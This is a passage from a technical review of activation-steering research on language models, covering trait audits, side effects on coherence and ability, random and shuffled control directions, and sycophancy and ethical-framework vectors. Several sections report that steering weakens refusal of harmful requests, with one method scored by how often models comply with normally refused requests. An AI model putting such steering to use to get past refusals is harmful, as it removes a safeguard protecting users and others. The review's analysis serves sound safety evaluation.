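A small effect can also mean that the probability being steered had little room to rise. Billa gives this explanation for gender, where steering raised the probability of "she" by 0.012 from about 0.4. The explanation is weak, because the probability could still have risen by about 0.6. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because a table in the same paper gives it as 0.151.

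Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) provide much better evidence in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They audited 53 traits in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinical conversation, general personality and style, primary-school teaching, and carrying out tasks as an agent. For each trait, they prompted the model to answer questions with and without the trait and took the difference in means. They then steered at strengths up to 2.5, and gpt-oss-20b scored the answers from 0 to 100.

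The labels depend on two numbers. The baseline is the average score without steering, and the gain is the score at strength 2.5 minus the score at strength 0, averaged over the layers tested.

- A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain at most 10.
- It is steerable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain at least 10.
- It is intractable if both are low, or if the procedure can't produce a usable direction.

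| Traits | Qwen: natural | Qwen: steerable | Qwen: intractable | gpt-oss: natural | gpt-oss: steerable | gpt-oss: intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The general traits for gpt-oss add up to 18 because the table omits "evil", for which the model refused to write examples.

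All nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness and pursuit of a goal, are natural in both models. Most of the teaching traits, including patience and gentleness, are too. Steering had the largest effect on exaggerated or undesirable styles. In Qwen, hyperbole gained 42 points, impoliteness 41 and hallucination 39. In gpt-oss, hyperbole gained 46 points, playfulness 40 and sycophancy 33.

A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results judged seven of the 17 clinical traits desirable. Six of them, including empathy and trustworthiness, are natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits is. The psychologist considered the seventh, an exploratory style of questioning, desirable only in moderation. This fits the idea that training has already pushed models towards the traits people want, which may explain their defaults, though it rests on one expert's opinion. The paper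 is also inconsistent about the other eleven traits, describing them all as steerable in the text but counting only ten in each model in the table.

A trait can be labelled natural even when its direction works well, because a trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points. Steering away from the trait would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run it systematically. Some traits labelled natural also scored lower after steering. Steering gpt-oss towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points, and steering it towards emotional containment (staying calm when a patient is distressed) lowered that score by 15. The gain compares only the strongest setting, 2.5, with no steering, and that strength may have been too much for these traits.

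Averaging over layers can make a steerable trait look intractable. Suppose steering raises a score by 40 points at one layer and by 0 at four others. The average gain is 8, below the cutoff of 10, although a user could choose the layer that works. The labels also depend on where that cutoff is set. Moving it to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits in a model, whereas moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points in either direction changed none.

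A full test of one trait in Qwen takes about ten hours on one graphics processor, so Zeng and colleagues propose checking the baseline first. Labels based only on the baseline and on whether the model would write examples matched the full results for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Some agreement is inevitable because the baseline is part of the definition, but relying on this check would have meant wrongly skipping only one steerable trait, optimism in gpt-oss, which was close to both cutoffs.

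Traits that steer well alone can fail when combined. Zeng and colleagues added the directions for every pair of the 19 general traits to Qwen at the same layer, each at strength 2.5. Both traits persisted in 64 of the 171 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both lost more than 20 points in 40. In all 40 of those pairs, both traits were steerable. When one trait was natural, it usually stayed strong whatever happened to the other, presumably because it depended less on the added direction. The researchers didn't lower the strengths for pairs, so the combined steering may have been too strong in some cases.

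### When no direction can be extracted

The intractable label covers two situations. For four general traits and one clinical trait in gpt-oss, steering along the extracted directions raised the average score too little. For "evil", the model refused to write the positive examples, so the researchers had no activations to average and couldn't extract a direction. This refusal doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the trait. For this one trait, Zeng and colleagues found that a direction from a related fine-tuned model could still steer the original model.

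## Side effects of steering

A direction can pass its test and still make the model worse in other ways. The text may become incoherent or drift away from the request. The model may lose an ability, such as solving arithmetic problems, while its sentences still read well. Steering may also change traits that nobody meant to change, such as how often the model gives examples or admits uncertainty.

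Each kind of damage needs its own measurement. Researchers usually have a judge model grade the steered answers for coherence and relevance. To measure loss of ability, they run a benchmark with and without steering and take the difference in accuracy. To detect changes in other traits, a judge has to score the same answers on a long list of behaviours besides the target. The concept score doesn't measure any of these side effects. AxBench's harmonic mean penalises incoherent text, but a model whose answer gets full marks for concept, relevance and fluency can still have become worse at mathematics.

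### Coherence and relevance

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours: personality traits, persona types, public figures, stylistic features and undesirable tendencies such as deception. They added difference-in-means directions at one layer and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for expression of the trait, coherence and relevance.

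The trait score rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, almost to zero at the highest strengths. A researcher who looks only at the trait score will therefore choose a strength at which the text has already deteriorated. Suppose the trait scores at strengths 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 80 and 85, and the coherence scores are 85, 70 and 40. That researcher would choose strength 3, which raises the trait score by 5 points over strength 2 but lowers coherence by 30.

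In Bas and Novak's overall comparison, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4. They describe the steering figures as averages over all trials and don't give the steering strength. If the trials include the whole range up to 20, the averages include many answers at strengths that nobody would use.

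Steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. The steering average could hardly be so high if it included strengths at which the trait collapses, so the good trait scores and the poor coherence scores may come from different strengths. The figure of 49.3 is therefore a weak estimate of how much well-tuned steering reduces coherence, though the curves show that some loss begins at low strengths.

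The amount of training data also affects how strongly a model can be steered before its text degrades. For a vegan persona, directions computed from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths and took more steering to ruin the text. A direction computed from few examples probably contains more noise, which disturbs the model without strengthening the concept.

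### The most steering for a limited loss of ability

Researchers can also fix the acceptable damage in advance and steer as far as it allows. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this with the method and the seven behaviours of Panickssery and colleagues, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The procedure keeps the choice of settings separate from the final test:

1. Compute a difference in means at every layer from pairs of opposite answers, and scale the seven directions at each layer to the same length.
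2. Choose a layer using separate validation questions. Raj first steers every layer at strengths 1 and −1, then tries nine strengths from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around the most responsive one.
3. At the chosen layer, measure the model's accuracy at each strength on three protected benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a scene).
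4. Discard every strength that might cost too much accuracy, and keep the one with the largest change in behaviour among the rest. Strength 0 is always allowed.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, and test them on new questions about the behaviour and new benchmark questions. A failure at this stage doesn't reopen the choice.

The change in behaviour is the rise in the average probability of the matching answer, counting only the two answers on offer. When the aim is to weaken the behaviour, a fall counts as the gain. For the loss of ability, let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy on the three benchmarks. A strength α is allowed if

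min(L₁, L₂, L₃) ≥ −ε

where ε is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If the lower ends are −0.8, −2.4 and −1.1 points, the strength passes with a budget of 3 but not with a budget of 1. The largest gain available at each budget forms what Raj calls the behaviour–capability frontier.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of change make 56 cases for each budget. With a budget of 1 point, the best allowed choice in 32 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the budget on new benchmark questions. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj reports survival rates of 37.5%, 72.7% and 76.8% for these settings. As shares of all 56 cases, they are 16%, 71% and 77%.

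Sampling error may explain some of the failures at 1 point, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/1500), or 0.58 points, so the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 and the setting fails. A test that allows a loss of only 1 point needs more questions.

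The three budgets together produced 109 distinct settings with nonzero strength. Their average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), so choosing the best settings on the validation questions hardly inflated the result. A gain of 0.124 is modest and would raise a probability of 50% to about 62%. The average also includes settings that later broke their budget and so weren't usable.

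### Gains from control directions

To check that the gain came from the learned directions, Raj replaced each one with three families of control directions, 20 of each for every setting:

- Random directions of the same length test whether any change of that size would have the same effect.
- Label-shuffled directions come from the same pairs of answers, but with the two answers in each pair swapped with a probability of one half.
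- Disruption-matched directions are random, but Raj adjusts their strength until they disturb the model's predictions on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours as much as the learned direction does.

The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with it, q:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The measure is 0 if steering changes nothing and grows with the difference between the probabilities with and without steering. Raj accepted a match within 10%, and 94.7% of the attempts met that criterion.

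| Average gain | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
| Random, same length | 0.004 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.009 | −0.011 |
| Disruption-matched | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The averages leave little doubt that the learned directions matter, but the results for single settings are less uniform. Raj counted how often the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, which is close to beating the best of them. Across the four models, it did so in 105 of the 109 settings against random directions, 92 against disruption-matched ones and 79 against label-shuffled ones.

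Shuffled directions are probably harder to beat because they still contain part of the concept. If the swaps leave more pairs in the right order than in the wrong one, the resulting direction points partly towards the behaviour, and scaling it up to full length strengthens that part. Other shuffles point away from the behaviour, so the average effect stays near zero even though a single shuffled direction can have a sizeable one.

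Raj used the controls to measure only the gain in the target behaviour, not benchmark accuracy, so we can't tell whether the concept itself reduced accuracy or whether any disturbance of that size would have reduced it as much.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj also tested the settings for the 3-point budget on two tasks that were not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.63%. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log P over the tokens of a text, so a rise means the steered model predicts ordinary text less well. Perplexity tended to rise more when the steering change was larger relative to a typical activation, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

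The GSM8K figure is rough because the test used only 64 problems. The confidence interval showed a clear loss in 14 of the 56 cases and included zero in the other 42. But the average loss of 10 points is far above the 3-point budget for the protected benchmarks. One likely reason is that a protected question requires a single choice between given answers, while a math problem requires many steered tokens, and one wrong step can spoil the solution.

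Free text revealed another kind of failure. Raj gave each model 24 open questions on each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which were steered:

| Behaviour | Steered to weaken it | No steering | Steered to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

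Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the settings had been selected using multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1, seven of the 24 answers when Raj steered against refusal and five of the 24 when Raj steered towards hallucination didn't end within 4,096 tokens. A multiple-choice test can't detect this problem. Raj removed those questions before grading, so the table doesn't reflect the worst breakdowns.

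### Behaviours that nobody targeted

When Raj steered one of the seven behaviours, the others changed only slightly. The probability of the answer matching the measured behaviour changed by 0.036 on average at the most sensitive depth and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths tested. However, seven behaviours are a small sample, and multiple-choice questions give other traits little chance to appear.

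In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored a much longer list of 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours ranged from empathy and humour to careful handling of numbers. A behaviour counted as steerable if steering along its direction moved its own score the intended way, which left 52, 52 and 47 behaviours to steer, respectively. Steering these could still change the scores of the others.

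A change in a trait is visible only if the prompt gives the trait an occasion to appear. Ong and colleagues therefore wrote 96 prompts, 16 for each of six situations, including a vague request, a bug in a program, an angry customer and a question that might be harmful. For each steered behaviour, they then found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which steering raised the text's perplexity under the unsteered model by at most 20% and the text was not too repetitive. The side effects they report therefore come from text that would pass a basic fluency check.

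The model answered each prompt four times at each of five strengths within this range. A judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings, and they defined the side effect as

side effect = (average slope over prompts) × (width of the range of strengths)

If the rating rises by 2 points per unit of strength and the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05, the side effect is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points. To judge significance, they divided the average slope by its standard error:

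t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

They then corrected for the thousands of pairs tested, so that on average at most about 5% of the effects they call significant should be false.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
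| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Side effects are common, but most are small. Each size is the change in score between the strongest negative and the strongest positive setting. Steering in only one direction from an unsteered model would produce about half that change, so the median effect would be 0.10 to 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The largest effects are substantial. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points over the full range.

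Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covers six measurements with a single random seed, which is too little data to estimate how often a random direction would have a noticeable side effect. But it does suggest that adding a vector doesn't by itself change the scores.

The judge's ratings are a weaker part of the evidence. A second judge, from another model family, agreed closely with the first on the answers both rated (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the rank correlations with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four of the 15 reached the target of 0.70. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one behaviour.

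### A few patterns behind many side effects

Side effects tend to occur together, so a behaviour with 33 of them changes the model in fewer than 33 independent ways. In all three models, one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. At one end of this pattern, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up its explanations step by step, and at the other it answers briefly. For instance, steering Gemma 3 4B towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points.

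Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variation, and the pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so the result isn't simply due to the judge preferring long answers on many scales. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation, so overlap between the behaviours' definitions can't explain the result either.

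About half of the significant side effects are due more to something other than the general shift between long and short answers. This matters for safety, because in the two Gemma models most of the effect on core safety behaviours, such as detecting harmful intent, came from outside that shift. In Qwen, the shift accounted for more than half of the effect. A researcher who checks only whether steering has made the answers longer would miss much of the effect on safety in either family.

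### Predicting side effects from the directions

The cosine between two directions takes almost no time to compute, but it predicted side effects poorly in two studies. Ong and colleagues found that, on behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained 19% of the variation in side effects in Qwen, 6% in Gemma 3 4B and 1% in Gemma 3 12B. The best of several refined measures of similarity reached 23%. Among the seven behaviours, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine and effect, and almost no relation between the absolute size of the cosine and the size of the effect.

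Two concepts can have opposite side effects on each other. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in these pairs.

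Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered answers they learn a matrix W, which predicts an activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. They also train a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for adding the direction w is

predicted side effect = (Ww) · r

The product Ww estimates what the added vector has become by the later layer, and the dot product measures how much of the other behaviour the result contains. The method also applies to behaviours that have a probe but no working steering direction.

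The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, the cosine got 66% to 75% right under the same rule, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear in any model. The affected behaviour's usual sensitivity to steering was a better predictor of the size of an effect. These predictions can help a researcher decide what to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the test.

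### Refusal

Weaker refusal is among the most serious side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering towards harmless goals, such as general helpful compliance or a particular style of output, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. One proposed safeguard is to check that a new direction has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. In Ong and colleagues' data, this similarity had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal in all three models, and the confidence intervals ruled out a correlation above about 0.2. A low cosine similarity is therefore no evidence that a direction is safe, and researchers have to compare how often the model refuses with and without steering. A comparison on ordinary and borderline prompts, like the one Ong and colleagues ran, still doesn't measure how well the model withstands deliberate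 attacks.

### Choosing the least disruptive change

The studies discussed so far add a fixed vector and then measure the damage. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead look for the change that does the least damage for a given amount of steering. They call their method COAST (collateral-damage minimizing activation steering).

Many different activations have the same cosine with a concept direction, and COAST chooses among them. Let h be the original activation and w the concept direction, both scaled to length 1, and let x be the new activation. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes the score for that feature by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging it over all other features gives

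damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of the matrices ffᵀ. Nobody has a list of all the features, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of hhᵀ over the activations of ordinary text instead. Changes are then expensive along directions in which ordinary activations are large. COAST looks for the x with the least damage that has length 1 and satisfies x · w = c, where c is the desired cosine.

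Suppose that w = (1,0,0), h = (0,0.6,0.8) and c = 0.6, and that a change in the second dimension does nine times as much damage as an equal change in either of the others. Turning h straight towards w gives (0.60,0.48,0.64), with a damage of 0.52. The point (0.60,0.57,0.56) has the same cosine with w but a damage of 0.43, because it changes the second dimension less. COAST starts from the straight turn and moves in small steps to points with less damage, keeping the length and the cosine fixed, then restores the activation's original length. In the tests, COAST slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4%.

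Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured steering success by how often the model complied with requests it would normally refuse, and ability by accuracy on six benchmarks of about 100 questions each. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition.

Most of this advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length, not from the choice of Σ. The straight turn, known as Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), also keeps the length but ignores Σ, and it does almost as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over steering strengths:

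| Model | All six: Slerp | All six: COAST | GSM8K: Slerp | GSM8K: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95 | 65.70 | 67.65 | 68.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10 | 60.43 | 60.29 | 62.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.41 | 71.39 | 61.74 | 62.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88 | 72.17 | 83.39 | 85.21 |

COAST and Slerp differ in overall accuracy by at most a third of a point, with COAST ahead on two models and Slerp on the other two. Steering success is higher with COAST on three of the four models, but by no more than about 2 points. The most consistent difference is on GSM8K, where COAST is ahead on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points. This could be a real benefit, since Raj found large losses on the same kind of problem, but the test is small and Nguyen and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

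Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage measure predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5 14B. But the data points cover many steering strengths, so almost any measure of the size of the change would correlate well with the loss. The comparison with Slerp is a better test of whether Σ adds anything, and it shows a small benefit. That comparison covers only steering against refusal, and they didn't measure shifts in other behaviours.

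## Controls that show whether the concept caused the effect

Steering a model strongly enough changes its text whatever the direction, so a change after steering doesn't show that the direction represents the concept. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with Gemma 4 31B. The study trained a linear probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, and then steered along the probe's direction while the model wrote stories. At one strength, steering against these social events lowered their share by 14 percentage points, as intended, but steering towards them also lowered it, by 12 points. The language model that labelled the events classified the narrative as broken down in 29 of the 30 stories steered against social events and 22 of the 30 steered towards them. Without either the opposite-sign test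 or the check for breakdown, the first result would have looked like a success.

Steering with both signs is therefore an easy first check. The same procedure passed it in OLMo 3.1 32B, where steering one way raised the score by 17 points and steering the other way lowered it by 24. Opposite effects from opposite signs rule out the possibility that any disturbance moves the score the same way. They don't show what the direction represents, so researchers also need to steer with control directions in the same way as with the real one.

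### Random directions

To make a random direction, a program draws each number of a vector z from a normal distribution and scales the result to length 1:

v = z / |z|

Steering with a random direction at the same strength as the concept direction shows what a push of that size does on its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the concept direction. The size of the cosine between them is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.014 when d is 5,000.

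Random directions can have effects of their own. Jung and colleagues tested one random direction, exactly perpendicular to the probe's direction, and it lowered the share of social events in OLMo's stories at both strengths where real steering worked. Steering towards social events therefore looks stronger when compared with this control than with unsteered stories, and steering against them looks weaker. Both effects remained, but one random direction isn't enough to show whether such a fall is typical. Ong and colleagues found that random directions had almost no effect on their 67 behaviours, but in the sycophancy test described below, random directions produced on average more than a quarter of the real direction's effect.

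Researchers therefore need many random directions, and the number limits how strong the evidence can be. With B controls, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well as the real direction) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real direction as one of the possible draws. With 20 controls, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real direction beats them all. If one control does as well, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. Raj used 20 directions for each kind of control, which is just enough to reach the usual 5% level for a single setting. Reaching 1% takes about 100 controls.

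A study of 500 concepts can use the same 100 random directions as controls for every concept, because random directions don't depend on the concept. If all the concepts share the same prompts, layer and steering strength, researchers can generate the randomly steered texts once and score them for each concept.

### Directions in the main subspace

Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match their controls by disturbance, measured as KL divergence on unrelated prompts. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute a direction against sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3 14B. An automated search then set the strength of this direction and of every control so that the KL divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without using any sycophancy scores. They measured each direction's effect as the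 average change, over 128 questions, in the gap between the logits of the wanted and unwanted answers. The real direction had an effect of 4.23.

They compared this with 320 controls of each of three kinds, and decided beforehand that the real direction had to beat each kind at the 1% level after correcting for the three comparisons.

| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Corrected p | Spread of cosines with the real direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
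|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 8% |
| Sign-shuffled pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25% |

The second kind of control deals with a weakness of the first. Activations vary a great deal along a few axes and very little along most others, and a purely random direction consists almost entirely of the others. The model may simply be insensitive to it. Luo and colleagues found the eight axes along which the activations varied most, put them in a matrix U, and mixed them with eight random numbers, a:

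v = Ua / |Ua|

These directions did much better than purely random ones, but none matched the real direction, so the effect requires more than a push along an axis the model uses heavily. However, the eight axes may include part of the concept, in which case some of these controls are weak versions of the real direction.

### Shuffled pairs

Shuffled directions, which Raj also used, come from the same training pairs as the real one. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, each shuffled direction is

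v = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n, where each ε is 1 or −1 at random

Shuffling is meant to break the link between the examples and the concept and leave everything else unchanged. The real direction failed this comparison because four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect.

Those four directions still contained the concept, since their cosines with the real direction were between 0.80 and 0.93. If ten pairs all have the difference (3,−1) and a shuffle reverses four of them, the average is (0.6,−0.2), which is the real direction at a fifth of its length. Adjusting the strength to match the disturbance then restores it in full. Reversing six pairs instead gives the exact opposite. When all the differences point the same way, every shuffle that doesn't cancel out gives either the real direction or its negative.

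Real pairs agree only in part. If u is the real direction scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosines (their standard deviation) is roughly

A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

A is 1 when all the differences lie along u, and smaller when they scatter. For the sycophancy direction, the formula gives 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so collecting more examples doesn't help. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two generations of Qwen, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

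A failure against shuffled pairs is therefore weak evidence against a direction. The control is hardest to beat when the pairs agree closely, and Braun found close agreement in behaviours that steer reliably. In a test of 500 concepts, counting how many beat their shuffled controls could therefore penalise the cleanest directions. According to Luo and colleagues, the p-value remains valid if the order within each pair would be arbitrary in the absence of the concept, but it no longer compares the direction with alternatives that lack the concept. They recommend publishing A and the cosines with the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

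The 960 controls also show that a vector only partly aligned with the real direction can produce most of the effect. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real direction had on average 73% of the full effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. At a cosine of −0.88, the effect was −80%. The effect clearly depends on the direction, but a good steering score isn't enough to identify one vector as the concept's direction. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool three kinds of control that differ in more than their cosines.

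Luo and colleagues also required the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes to beat the controls, as a test of the worst cases. That change was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved clearly the wrong way, and the direction failed against all three kinds of control. Another direction, for continuing English text in French, met both requirements in Qwen3 14B and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

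Shuffling also can't distinguish the concept from something that always accompanies it in the pairs. In the sycophancy pairs, every wanted answer begins with "No" and every unwanted one with "Yes". Reversing pairs at random breaks both the link with sycophancy and the link with "No", so a direction that beats its shuffled controls may still represent only disagreement.

Luo and colleagues tested for this by changing the prompts instead of the direction. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A direction that makes the model stick to the facts should raise the score for correct answers when the user is wrong without lowering it much when the user is right. They ran the test on two models with two scoring methods. The score with mistaken users rose in all four cases, so testing only those users would have suggested four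 successes. In three of the four, the score with users who were right fell by more than the allowed 0.10, as would happen if steering made the model contradict everyone.

The results were different for free-text answers, which three people rated. Steering DeepSeek raised the share of correct facts by 17 points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. In Qwen, the only model that passed on the scores, the share rose by less than 2 points. Neither result is precise with 64 facts, but they show that a model can fail one version of this control and pass another.

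### A competing concept as the control

None of these controls can distinguish a concept from related concepts. A direction meant for one political stance might represent a general readiness to take sides, and it would still outperform any number of random vectors. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compares each direction with one built the same way for a rival ethical theory. The two theories are Kantian deontology, where an act's rightness depends on whether it follows the right kind of rule, and act utilitarianism, where it depends on how much the act adds to overall welfare.

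Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B received moral dilemmas, once with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons, and once with an instruction defining one of the two frameworks. The difference in activations between the two prompts gave the direction for that framework. Three algorithms and several sets of examples produced 48 directions per model, 24 for each framework.

A judge model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored each answer for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for using the framework's standard, for applying it to the case and for resting the conclusion on it, and the total divided by 6 is the score. Let K(v) and U(v) be the Kantian and utilitarian scores under a direction v. The specificity of a pair of directions is then

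½ × [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

If both directions raise both scores from 0.5 to 0.7, each increases its own target score by 0.2 and would look successful next to a random control. But the specificity is 0, because both directions have the same effect on the scores.

Xu and Sun set their thresholds using four trial dilemmas, before they had any scores for the eight held-out ones. A pair counted as specific only if its specificity reached 1/12, which is half a point on the judge's scale. A separate usefulness rule required a direction to raise the score for its own framework by at least 1/12, beat random directions by at least 1/24, and do almost no harm to coherence, factual accuracy or refusals.

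The held-out test produced 3,792 scored responses per model, and no combination of algorithm and strength met the usefulness rule. Three had met it on the trial dilemmas, with gains of 0.09 to 0.10, but their scores fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on the held-out dilemmas. Specificity was below 1/12 for all 18 combinations with a positive strength, and the upper end of the confidence interval never exceeded about 0.05. Telling the model which framework to use separated the scores by 0.74 to 0.98, so the judge could tell the frameworks apart.

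The test is smaller than it looks from the number of responses. The responses come from eight dilemmas, each with the instruction before or after the text, so nearly all of them are steered answers to the same 16 prompts. Xu and Sun repeated the main comparison on 24 more dilemmas and got the same result.

The two directions in a pair mostly moved the scores together. At the lower strength, between 19% and 59% of pairs produced the same answer word for word, which can be checked without a judge. In Qwen, most of these answers were also identical to the unsteered one, so the steering there was probably too weak to do much. At greater strengths and other layers, a few pairs in OLMo and one in Llama reached the threshold, with specificities of 0.09 to 0.16. In the OLMo pairs, both directions lowered the utilitarian score, but the Kantian one lowered it more.

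The judge is the weaker part of this evidence. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, put every combination it scored in the same category as the first judge did, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. Their scores also differed on whether steering raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen. The evidence is therefore firm that the two directions have similar effects, but not on whether those effects raise or lower the scores.

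A random direction in this study was also not neutral. At the same length as the framework directions, it lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian score unchanged. Judged only by the difference between the two scores, it would have looked mildly Kantian. Specificity avoids this error because it averages over both frameworks, which cancels any drift that both directions share.

The overlap between the Kantian and utilitarian directions suggests why they are interchangeable. Their cosine was 0.85 to 0.90, and only 5% to 8% of their squared length distinguished them. The shared part was similar to the direction for an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework. Subtracting one framework's direction from the other's removes this shared part. At its natural length, the remainder steered no better than a random direction, but at greater strengths it achieved a quarter to two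 fifths of the separation that prompting did, without much loss of quality.

### What this implies for stances, moods and traits

This is the clearest test so far for stances, and it gives researchers reason to doubt any stance direction compared only with random vectors. It doesn't prove that stances can't be steered. Supporters and opponents of a policy reach opposite conclusions, so they may be easier to separate than Kantians and utilitarians, who often recommend the same act for different reasons.

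Moods look more promising. Xu and Sun built directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and the cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice its natural length, each direction moved the text towards its own tone in all three models, with specificities of 0.22 to 0.28. But this result covers only one pair of opposites. Directions for similar moods may overlap much more, and readers in the study by Diallo and colleagues found that text steered towards anger also sounded disgusted and sad.

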